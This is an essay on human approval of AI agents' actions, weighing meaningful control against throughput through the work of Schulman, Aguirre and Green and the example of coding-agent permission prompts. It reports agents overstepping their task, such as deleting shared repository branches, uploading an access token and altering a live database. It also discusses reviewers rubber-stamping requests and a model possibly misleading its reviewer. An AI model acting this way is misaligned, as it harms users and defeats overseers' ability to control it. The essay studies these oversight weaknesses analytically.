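# Rubber-stamp approval and the trade-off between real human control and throughput

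## What human approval of a decision is, and how it limits output

Rubber-stamp approval is sign-off by a person who hasn't examined a decision closely enough to stop a bad one. It matters for AI because many AI systems now act as well as advise, and their makers and regulators often rely on human approval to keep those actions safe. Examining an action properly takes time, which limits how much work the system can finish. Coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and run software on a person's behalf, are the smallest-scale example of this problem.

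### Two ways of answering a permission prompt

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it stops and asks the user before running a command or modifying a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Manual approval was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing it with an automatic check on its individual and team plans.

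Suppose the agent asks to run "python3 setup.py", a short command that developers see constantly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses it as an example of an opaque prompt, because a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains without being shown that code. A careful user reads the script and checks that it does what the task needs before approving or refusing. A user acting from habit recognises the command and clicks. Both leave the same record of one request and one approval, and the result is usually the same too. If the script would delete something it shouldn't, however, the careful user can notice and refuse, while the other user lets it run.

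Developers have described both losing time to approval prompts and approving them without proper review. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer recounts being in the middle of a software release when Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time to run a log-reading command that he had already approved more than once in that session. Each prompt made him read the command, judge it, click, and find his place again, by which time the agent had another request waiting. He then changed the settings so that the agent could run any shell command outside a list of forbidden ones. In Atomic Object's *Permission Fatigue Is a Security Risk*, a developer admits to allowing the thirty-ninth and fortieth requests of the day without really reading them. These anecdotes don't show how common either experience is.

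Commands that should be stopped rarely look like attacks. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior includes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third that tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these to a model taking initiative that the user had not intended. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also observes that an agent can stay within every permission boundary and still exceed the scope of its task. A bad decision is therefore one that the responsible person would refuse after reviewing it properly, whether or not a rule forbids it.

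### What it takes for a person to be in control

Tool AI is AI that works under human direction and has no authority to make important decisions itself. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who used it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. According to *Tools versus agents*, he described a tool as a system that works out which action would best serve a given aim, then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent takes the action itself. His example of a tool, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, was Google Maps, which plots a route but leaves the driving to the user.

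A coding agent that must ask before each command falls between Karnofsky's two types, because it can act, but only with a person's permission. How close it comes to a tool depends on how carefully the user reviews its requests. If the user approves everything unread, the agent has, in practice, the authority to decide.

Engineers say a system has a human in the loop when an action waits for a person's approval before it takes effect. Many writers use the phrase more loosely. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply it to any development or deployment in which people take an active part, including those who only give feedback or label data. They trace it to three separate traditions: aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises force; and machine learning, where human responses become training material.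 Only the narrow sense limits output directly, because it makes the machine wait. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this runtime approval and finds that no other category of safeguard in its survey pauses the agent and hands the decision to a person.

A single approval can cover one command or many, depending on the product and the permission the user grants. Some products ask the user to approve each command. Devin, another coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan and later the pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before merging. Copilot CLI and Codex, coding agents from GitHub and OpenAI, let the user approve one action or grant a permission that lasts for the session or longer.

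A person has meaningful human control over a decision when they understand it, have time to examine it, and have the authority and ability to change it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and found seven that called for "meaningful" human involvement, none of which defined it precisely. He drew three components from them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to override the algorithm, must understand how it reaches its results, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the recommendation. Time is not a separate component, but a reviewer needs it to weigh all the relevant information.

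The ability to change a decision also depends on the interface. A prompt with two buttons only lets the user approve or reject an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers this kind of confirmation. It also has a second mode, described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), that lets a person change the details of the proposed action or add context before it runs.

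Rubber-stamp approval is approval by a person who has no real control over the decision. As Mitchell and colleagues write, "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". One cause is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many approval requests. According to the Singapore Consensus, Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both named it as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. *Let the Agent Do It?* also lists habit and the need to keep moving as causes, and cautions against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust. Even a conscientious reviewer is rubber-stamping if they have four seconds per request or cannot see what is in the script they are approving.

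### Approval rate and catch rate

Companies can easily count approvals and work out the approval rate, which is the share of all requests that reviewers approve. The rate that matters for safety is the catch rate, the share of bad decisions that reviewers stop. People can easily confuse the two because a reviewer who approves almost everything sounds careless.

If 10 of 1,000 commands are bad, a perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the other 990. An inattentive reviewer approves all 1,000. A third reviewer refuses 10 randomly chosen harmless commands and approves every bad one.

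| Reviewer | Commands approved | Approval rate | Bad commands stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 990 | 99.0% | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Inattentive | 1,000 | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Arbitrary | 990 | 99.0% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The best and worst possible reviewers differ by one percentage point in approval rate, and the arbitrary reviewer matches the perfect one exactly. A little algebra shows why. Let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of good requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Then

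approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

When bad requests are rare, *b* is small, so raising *c* from 0 to 1 barely changes the total. A modest number of mistaken refusals can outweigh that change.

The approval rate limits how high the catch rate can be. Reviewers cannot have stopped more bad requests than they refused, so the catch rate is at most (1 − approval rate) ÷ *b*, where *b* is the share of requests that are bad. If reviewers approve 97% of requests and 10% are bad, they have caught at most 30% of the bad ones. If only 1% are bad at the same approval rate, they could have caught none, some or all of them. Without an estimate of *b*, the approval rate cannot show whether the process is safe or unsafe.

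Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); an earlier Anthropic article gave 93%. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that so high a rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. As support, it notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that users will refuse things, but it is weaker evidence that they approve commands without reviewing them, because a plan gives them more to disagree with, such as its approach or taste, than a request to list the files in a folder.

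Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests were bad, and in ordinary work nobody knows that beforehand. The usual solution is to place known bad requests, called seeded test cases, among real ones and see whether reviewers stop them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, recommends this practice to organisations that deploy agents. Anthropic used a version of it in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

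Human approval does not guarantee protection against unwanted actions. In one condition of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules in advance that let an agent take some kinds of action freely, barred others, and required it to ask about the rest. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task. When asked, participants had approved 133 of these, or about nine in ten, and the other 15 ran automatically. The 148 exclude actions that participants blocked, so they cannot be used to calculate what share of unwanted actions participants caught.

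### The limit that review time sets

Throughput is the number of decisions or pieces of work completed per unit of time. Where every decision needs a person's approval, throughput has a ceiling that follows from division:

decisions approved per day ≤ total reviewer time per day ÷ review time per decision.

Review time is the time a reviewer spends examining one decision. A reviewer with six hours a day for the work can approve at most 4,320 decisions at five seconds each, 180 at two minutes each, or 36 at ten minutes each. Once reviewers are fully occupied, a faster agent lengthens the queue without increasing the number of approvals.

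Actual output will be lower than this. The developer in *Stop asking me* lost time reading each prompt and then finding his place again. The ceiling rises in proportion to the number of reviewers, so ten reviewers who spend two minutes on each request can approve at most 1,800 a day. Approving larger units of work also raises it, since one approval of a plan can allow dozens of commands to run. The reviewer then has to judge all of those commands from the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

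Reid and colleagues turn the ceiling into an operating rule. For each level of risk, an organisation should set the maximum load a reviewer can sustain in a given period. It should also track approvals per hour and the time reviewers spend on each item. When requests exceed the maximum, it should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers, protecting review time even if output falls.

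The same division applies to a firm or a whole economy. The growth ceiling is the most output that either can produce while people must approve its decisions. It depends on how many people can review, how long each review takes, and how much output each approved decision allows.

### The dilemma

Anyone who predicts that AI under human control will be highly productive is assuming that reviews are short, since reviewers have limited hours. But the claim that human approval makes such a system safe assumes that reviews are long enough for people to find what is wrong, and reviewers generally catch fewer errors as they hurry. With a fixed number of reviewers and a fixed set of decisions to approve, both assumptions cannot hold. In the example above, one person can make 4,320 approvals a day at five seconds each. If safety requires two minutes each, the same output takes 24 people.

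The essay *Keep The Future Human* argues against building AI more capable than people. Its chapter *Engineering the future* says that tool AI can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants", but requires that humans stay "deeply and centrally involved" in what the system does and make the key decisions themselves. The chapter acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive. It reserves only important decisions for people, so machines could settle small ones quickly. How far human involvement conflicts with the promised benefits depends on how many decisions count as important and how long a person needs for each, and the chapter does not estimate either.

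In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, AI researcher Schulman (2023) proposes that AI systems ask for approval before any consequential action, and that approval count only when the person understands the reasons, drawbacks and benefits. Green holds that rules requiring human oversight give a false sense of security because people cannot reliably do what the rules expect of them. Anthropic has moved to automatic checks that let safe actions proceed and block risky ones, with people brought in for exceptions. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat people's capacity to verify what machines have done as the main limit on economic growth.

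## The case for requiring informed human approval

Some actions are hard to undo. Once an AI assistant has paid a fraudster, handed over a password or dismissed an employee, a person who notices the mistake can only limit the damage. If the assistant has to wait for approval, that person can prevent the mistake, and can also refuse an action that no rule forbids. But they can do either only if they understand the action well enough to recognise a mistake, so some advocates of human approval have asked for much more than an approval button.

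### Schulman's leash

Schulman presented his proposal in December 2023 as a preliminary and "deeply flawed" idea. He assumed, optimistically, that developers will manage to make powerful AI systems do roughly what people intend, but he still expected people to be at risk of losing control. Once AI outperforms people at nearly every job, he argued, companies will have strong economic reasons to let it make their decisions. Firms run by AI could also move much faster than firms run by people, and he thought armies and governments might hand over their decisions too. In this account, people give up control because they benefit from doing so, without any AI having to rebel.

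He called his remedy a leash, though he admitted the word was slightly wrong because the AI would restrain itself. Developers would build the system to ask for a person's informed approval before any consequential action. The AI might first need to teach the person the background, and might even quiz them to check that they understood.

Suppose an AI system that handles a company's purchasing wants to move a large contract to a new supplier. An ordinary prompt would show the manager a name, a price and buttons to approve or reject. Under Schulman's rule, the system would have to explain why it prefers the new supplier, what the company would lose by leaving the old one and what could go wrong. It could not sign until the manager had shown they understood the explanation. The manager might still decide badly, but would know enough to object. The rule also stops the system from taking any consequential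 action it cannot explain to a person.

Schulman left the definition of a consequential action open. His examples were a transaction of high enough value and an action that significantly affects someone, such as firing them. He also wanted existing assistants to ask before spending a user's money or giving the user's credentials to another site, which would help against phishing and give developers practice with the rule. He considered the proposal challenging but achievable with the alignment techniques of the time.

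These examples leave hard cases. An agent could make a hundred small payments, each under the threshold, that add up to more than one large payment. An agent in Anthropic's incident log deleted branches of a shared code repository, which is not a transaction and affects people only indirectly. A workable definition would have to cover cumulative effects and irreversible actions. Each addition stops more harm but sends the reviewer more requests, leaving less time to understand each one.

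Schulman conceded that people would press to drop the rule because it slows things down. He was more worried that regulators, once involved, would feel pressure to stop AI from doing things it should be able to do. His example was the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied to keep them. If every occupation won similar protection, the public would lose many of the benefits of AI.

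Both weaknesses concern the definition of a consequential action. Businesses would want a short list of such actions, and workers whose jobs are at risk would want a long one. Regulators could resist some of this pressure by asking which bad decisions the required person would stop. If nobody can name one, the requirement protects a job without improving safety.

### Aguirre's conditions for control

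Schulman's rule restrains how capable AI systems act. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would also restrict which systems companies may build. He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks), and intelligence (matching or exceeding human experts). He wants governments to keep companies from building systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people, at least until someone can show that such systems can be controlled.

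He calls most of what remains tool AI. His category is wider than Karnofsky's, since it includes an autonomous bot that can do little besides bid in auctions.

Aguirre's standard for meaningful control requires people to make the key decisions themselves and the developer to guarantee limits on what the system does autonomously. He defines a guarantee as a numerical probability for some event, together with a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, including the average time between failures.

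The guarantee matters because reviewers cannot examine everything. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 small actions a day without asking, and its developer can show that each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. The owner should expect at most about one serious harm every hundred days, and can decide beforehand whether to accept that risk. Without that limit, the owner has no basis for choosing which actions to leave unreviewed.

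Developers are far from offering such guarantees for general AI agents. Aguirre hopes to get them from formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can shut it down. He says programmers can already do this for quite short programs and simple properties, but he calls extending it to AI systems "very ambitious". His condition on human involvement has also become harder to meet. In March 2025 he wrote that most AI systems already satisfied it. That was true of chatbots that only answered questions, but it is less true of coding agents that run commands without asking.

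Aguirre expects people to keep most of the benefits of AI under these limits. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of the AI company DeepMind, who thought that models of the GPT-4 generation could drive 20 or 30 years of economic growth even if nobody trained a larger one. He also points out that some of the most useful systems are narrow. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He argues that waiting would do less harm than rushing, because people can build more powerful systems later if they learn to do so safely, but they may not recover from a catastrophe.

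None of this evidence measures output under required approval. Webb discussed how much existing models could contribute but didn't say how many of their decisions a person would have to approve. AlphaFold makes predictions that scientists then use, so it takes no actions of its own for a person to approve.

Aguirre proposes limiting the speed of the machines and assumes no particular speed of review. Governments would cap the computing speed of any running AI system at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, and the chips themselves could enforce the cap. He equates this limit to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The cap is mainly meant to prevent an AI system from improving itself at runaway speed, and it might do so. It would do little for the reviewer, because a coding agent running on a tiny fraction of that hardware can already produce requests faster than a person can read them.

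### Approval before an AI system copies or improves itself

An approval rule is easier to defend when it covers few decisions. In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Chinese and Western scientists agreed that an AI system must have "explicit human approval and assistance" before it copies or improves itself, which includes creating new systems with similar or greater abilities. They met in Beijing in March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

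The case for approval is very strong here. An AI system that copies itself freely may soon be running on machines that nobody can find, and one that builds a more capable successor may leave people with a system they can no longer control. Decisions to train a major new model are also rare enough that each review can take weeks. The participants asked for human assistance as well as approval, so that the AI could not finish the process by itself even after someone had clicked to approve it.

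They also proposed ways to enforce the rule. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and countries would have access to global markets only if an international audit found their rules adequate. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines.

But the IDAIS statement does not define approval or require the person to understand what they are approving, so a hurried signature would satisfy its wording. "Improve" is also hard to define. Aguirre notes that AI already contributes more and more to its own improvement, and much of that contribution can be small code changes. If a person must approve each change, they again face a long queue, but if they approve only the training run, they may have to rely on thousands of changes that nobody examined.

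### What the person has to understand

The safety argument depends on the approver understanding the action, which a click alone doesn't ensure. Claude Code's permission prompts therefore don't test Schulman's proposal, because users approve nearly all of them without being asked to explain what a command does or why the agent is trying to run it. A fair test would require people to understand each action before deciding on it, independently check that they did, and measure how many bad actions they stopped.

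People can give informed approval without being experts, just as a patient who knows an operation's purpose, risks and alternatives can give informed consent without being able to perform it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar comparison with professional advisers, and proposes that AI systems should owe their users loyalty and openness and obtain informed consent for important decisions. It also recommends giving people forecasting tools, because someone can have full authority over a decision and still fail to foresee its results.

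Patients, however, can get a second opinion, whereas in Schulman's description the AI proposing the action also teaches the person and sets the quiz. If its explanation is wrong or leaves out the main risk, the person can answer every question correctly and still approve a bad action. The leash has the same weakness, because the model enforces it on itself. This fits his assumption that alignment mostly works, but if alignment fails, the model may mislead the reviewer or not stop to ask at all. A second AI system or a human specialist could check the explanation, but that would take more time.

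Outside barriers can hold back a system that does not pause for approval. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) recommends physical keys and rules that require several people to authorise an action. It warns that purely digital processes often lack such barriers, and gives the examples of financial transfers at machine speed and changes to cloud systems by anyone with the right credentials. An outside barrier works whether or not the model pauses on its own, but it does not inform the person holding the key, so a safe system would need both the barrier and an explanation of the proposed action.

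There may also be actions that no explanation can make clear to a person in a reasonable time. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose staff all work at a hundred times the executive's speed, or fifty times in his later paper, *Control Inversion* (2025). At the lower ratio, an executive who spends one hour on a decision delays it by fifty hours of company time. By then the staff will have stopped waiting or moved on to other things, and the facts behind the decision may have changed. Aguirre concludes that differences in speed and complexity would make human control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) impossible or meaningless.

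Aguirre and Schulman therefore differ on what to do as AI becomes more capable. Schulman relies on the AI to teach people what they need to know. Aguirre thinks this stops working at some point and would forbid companies from building systems beyond it. Neither has evidence of where that point lies, and it probably varies by task. A person may be able to follow the reasons for a dismissal long after losing track of how an AI system designs computer chips.

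### Competitors who skip the step

In an interview with Schulman, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that firms and countries that keep people in the loop will lose to those that do not. He compared the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When only part of a process gets faster, the rest limits the overall gain.

If approvals take 10% of the time a firm needs for its work, and AI does the other 90% ten times faster, the work takes 10% + 9% = 19% of the original time. A rival that skips approvals needs only 9%, so it is about twice as fast. If AI becomes a hundred times faster, the firm that keeps approvals needs 10.9% and the rival 0.9%, which makes the rival twelve times as fast. However fast the AI gets, the first firm can never exceed ten times its original speed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* presents the same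 effect as a safety benefit, because mandatory authorisation delays most constrain the most efficient agents, which have little wasted time to absorb a delay.

The rival can gain this advantage without abolishing approval. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose competitors use advanced AI to make faster and better decisions. The executive's own AI repeatedly gives good advice, and the executive understands less and less of how it gets results. Aguirre asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". The company could reach that point without changing its rules, because less careful review takes less time and leaves the same record of approval.

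Schulman first told Patel that if firms without people were winning, governments would have to require companies to keep someone in the loop. Patel replied that a government would have to define which processes count as important, monitor every company and secure the cooperation of every other country, and he asked what would happen if China refused. Schulman agreed that this would be difficult and suggested that the companies providing the models could impose the requirement instead.

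That suggestion is more practical, because there are far fewer leading model developers than companies using their models. It also suits the leash, which developers would build into the model. Its weak point is open models, which anyone can download. Aguirre warns that users can strip the safeguards from these models, so a firm that wanted to avoid asking for approval could switch to one.

Schulman also questioned whether firms run by AI would do better. They might outperform other firms most of the time but occasionally fail very badly, because AI may cope worse with unusual situations. A firm with informed reviewers would then be slower but better protected against rare disasters. That protection gives it a competitive advantage only if careless firms bear the losses from their own disasters, and much of the damage may fall on customers or the public.

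Legal liability would shift more of the cost back to the firm. Schulman mentioned this briefly, and Aguirre develops it in detail. Under Aguirre's proposal, developers and operators of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would be liable for any harm their systems caused, even if they were not at fault, and executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary liability would apply if a system was weak, narrow or "passive", meaning that it could do very little without direct human involvement. This would give companies a financial reason to keep people in the loop. Regulators would have to check how closely those people were involved, because a firm could otherwise claim the exemption by employing someone to approve actions without reviewing them.

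Requiring approval only for a short list of consequential actions would also weaken the competitive objection. If approvals took 1% of the firm's original working time instead of 10%, its maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 100 times. Some firms might accept that limit in return for fewer disasters and lower liability, although rivals without any limit would still be faster.

Patel wondered whether developers should make sure a model does what its user wants before releasing it, so that nobody needs to be in the loop. Schulman accepted that letting AI systems run firms might be fine if they were completely benevolent and more accountable than people, but he thought that was a long way off. He thought AI-run firms were more likely to look better in the short term while still having serious problems. If he is right, firms that drop informed approval will seem successful until something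 goes badly wrong, and governments that want to keep it will have to require it before they have much evidence of harm.

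## The case that required approval gives false assurance

Governments have required human approval for years, mostly for algorithms that help their own agencies make decisions. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that these requirements don't protect the public and help agencies adopt systems they should reject.

### What the rules expect of reviewers

Green surveyed 41 policies: 23 laws or bills, eight guidance documents and ten policies on two American risk-assessment tools. The seven that call for "meaningful" human involvement require the most of reviewers. The other 34 either restrict decisions that a machine makes alone or stress that officials remain free to disregard its output.

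Green first objects that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. An agency can comply with a ban on fully automated decisions by having an employee sign each output, even if the employee only glances at it. Leaving officials free to disagree helps only if they can tell which outputs are wrong, and Green concludes from the research that they often cannot. They follow bad recommendations and override some good ones. Even the stricter rules depend on reviewers understanding the algorithm, and a written explanation may not be enough for that.

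Agencies also tend to adopt algorithms because they doubt human judgement. Green and Kak (2021), in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, point out that people then have to oversee tools meant to make up for human deficiencies. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a related mistake as the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' shorthand for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume the pair will have the strengths of both. The combination has its own problems, such as a person who stops paying attention because the machine is usually right.

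### How a weak check can leave people worse off

Suppose caseworkers at a benefits agency decide 10,000 claims a year and get 800 wrong. A vendor offers an algorithm that would get 1,000 wrong by itself, so the agency has no reason to buy it. The vendor then proposes that a person approve each decision. The agency assumes reviewers will catch half the errors, leaving 500, and buys the system. If reviewers actually catch a tenth of them, the agency gets 900 claims wrong, 100 more than before. The new system makes fewer errors than the caseworkers did only if reviewers catch more than 20% of the algorithm's errors, and nobody measured how many they catch.

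Green's second objection is that human oversight rules give agencies this kind of cover for faulty or controversial algorithms. One of his examples is the Loomis case, in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, on the understanding that they would still use their own discretion. If judges cannot tell when the score is wrong, their discretion does little to justify using it.

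The promise of a human reviewer can also reassure the public. Johann Laux said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast (2026) that people in empirical studies trust an AI system more when told there is a human in the loop. This trust helps a company or government that wants people to accept its system, whether or not the reviewer stops any mistakes.

### The moral crumple zone

When such a system fails, the reviewer is easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over what the technology did.

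One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. Backup pipes could not replace that flow because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained away.

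Nothing in the control room showed the position of those valves. The operators also had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Believing that the system had too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

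Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without "human failures". Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but she complains that the public paid much less attention to the people who had designed the control room, and to managers who had known for weeks about the clogging and had told workers to cut corners on valve tests.

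Elish's article also discusses Tesla's 2015 plan for automatic lane changes, which is a closer example than Three Mile Island, where the operators were running a plant rather than approving a machine's proposals. Under Tesla's plan, the car would choose the manoeuvre and the driver would "sign off" by clicking the turn signal. If the car then hit something, the company could point out that the driver had approved the lane change, though the driver might have had a second or two to check a decision that the software had made using its own sensors.

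Safety rules can produce the same result. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, even though software controls most of a typical flight. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

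Operators can also be at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down, possibly at a streamed programme. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within about a week, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that prosecutors might charge the driver. The driver's inattention doesn't excuse disabling the emergency braking, but anyone who blames only the driver has no reason to ask why it was disabled.

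Elish acknowledges that operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Plaintiffs and newspapers blamed the machine. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. She also examines public perceptions of fault, which can influence courts but don't determine legal liability.

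Chiodo, Müller and colleagues extend the argument to AI in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025). They warn that human review can keep a faulty system in use because the reviewer takes responsibility for its errors. They sort failures of review into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Only one of these is the reviewer, so an organisation that responds to every failure by disciplining or retraining reviewers may leave the other causes in place.

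### Public agencies and AI agents

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) makes a similar criticism of the rules that American states such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building for public-sector AI. He welcomes their inventories and impact assessments, but warns that human oversight could become "procedural theater" if officials treat a reviewer's presence as proof of judgement.

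Spatola, a social psychologist, traces the problem to agencies buying AI to save time and reduce workload. Managers therefore measure speed, and employees learn that they lose more by questioning the system than by accepting its answer. He reports from his own research that people who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. An agency could therefore increase its throughput while catching a smaller share of the AI's errors.

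AI agents make review harder still. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh explain that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. A small mistake can spread through several connected systems before anyone notices it. The primer recommends limiting agents' actions in advance and assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

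The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that people lose the skill to supervise an AI system if they stop doing the work themselves. It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without autopilot, and rules that require reviewers to show they can override it.

### Green's alternative

Spatola, Passi and Singh all want better review, but Green would first ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. He proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. In the first stage, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. In the second, the public must have a chance to review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only if it wins approval.

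The benefits agency in the example above would have to test its reviewers before buying the system. If they caught a tenth of the errors, the public would learn that the new system would probably get more claims wrong than the caseworkers did. The agency could redesign the review and test it again, find a better algorithm, or keep its caseworkers. It could not answer the objection by promising that a person would check every decision.

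This would move responsibility to the officials who choose the system, before it harms anyone. But it would also slow the adoption of good algorithms, and the agency would produce the evidence for a system it already wanted. Public approval helps only if someone outside the agency has the skill to check that evidence.

### Where review does work

Although reviewers often fail, they can catch errors that matter. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (World Economic Forum, 2026) describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases, or roughly 640 scans. The radiologists were right in nearly nine out of ten of those disagreements, and found hundreds of blood clots that the tool missed. They approved the tool's results about 98% of the time, as often as Claude Code users approve requests, yet their review was clearly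 valuable. The figures don't give a catch rate, because they leave out any clots that both the radiologists and the tool missed.

Radiologists have advantages that many reviewers lack. They trained to read scans without the tool, and they can look at the same image it analysed. A judge who receives a risk score has to assess a prediction about a future event, often without knowing how the algorithm produced it. Even in difficult conditions, reviewers sometimes catch mistakes, and Green himself cites a study in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

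Green's proposal allows for such cases, since an agency with evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes could use them. He objects to governments assuming that review works and writing that assumption into law. His critics can reasonably answer that weak review may still be better than none. In the benefits example, review reduced errors from 1,000 to 900, so a rule requiring it would help if the agency were going to use the algorithm anyway, but would do harm if the agency would otherwise have kept its caseworkers. Evidence that reviewers perform badly doesn't show which of these an agency would have done.

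### Who answers for the decision

Removing the reviewer may also remove the person responsible. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) defend human oversight partly on this ground in *Better together*. Legal liability exists to compensate victims and deter harm. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and it doesn't fear punishment. If a doctor confirms an AI system's diagnosis, the patient can hold the doctor to account.

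They also value a reviewer's empathy. A teacher who sees a student repeatedly fail can talk to the student, discover an undiagnosed learning disability and extend a deadline, whereas an automatic marking system might just record another failure. The three authors accept that reviewers may lack time or knowledge, or rely too much on the machine, but the extra safeguard still seems preferable to them, at least from a regulator's point of view.

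The liability argument shows that some person or organisation must answer for the decision, but that need not be the reviewer. The company that built the system and the agency that chose it can both pay compensation and make the system safer. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability towards people outside the loop for similar reasons. Green would leave operators partly accountable, so a reviewer who ignored an obvious mistake could not blame everything on the agency. But he argues that the present rules let vendors and agencies avoid their share of accountability.

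Giving reviewers more control can make it harder to decide who is responsible, a trade-off that Chiodo and colleagues find unavoidable. When a person and a machine pass work back and forth, outsiders can see more of how they reached the result but have more trouble telling which of them caused an error. If the person can only stop the machine or let it continue, responsibility is easier to assign, but the person understands less of what they are answering for. The researchers still regard the power to stop the machine as a crucial safety role.

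Governments can also protect the right to appeal without having a person approve every decision. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, reviewing each one for ten minutes takes about 1,670 hours. If 300 people appeal, hearing each appeal for an hour takes 300 hours, and the official can talk to the person concerned. But appeals don't help people who never realise that a decision was wrong, and they come too late for harms that nobody can undo. They can also become a formality. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that European law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review.

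Green and his critics still disagree about what governments should do when nobody knows whether review works. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency has evidence that review works, while Corrêa and her co-authors would rather have an imperfect reviewer than none. Green's answer is more practical for public agencies than for software companies, because agencies can keep making decisions without the algorithm and already answer to voters. A software company doesn't need public approval to let a coding agent run commands, and its developers may not want to give the agent up. For them, the realistic alternative to weak human approval may be an automatic check.

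## The case for automatic checks with people handling exceptions

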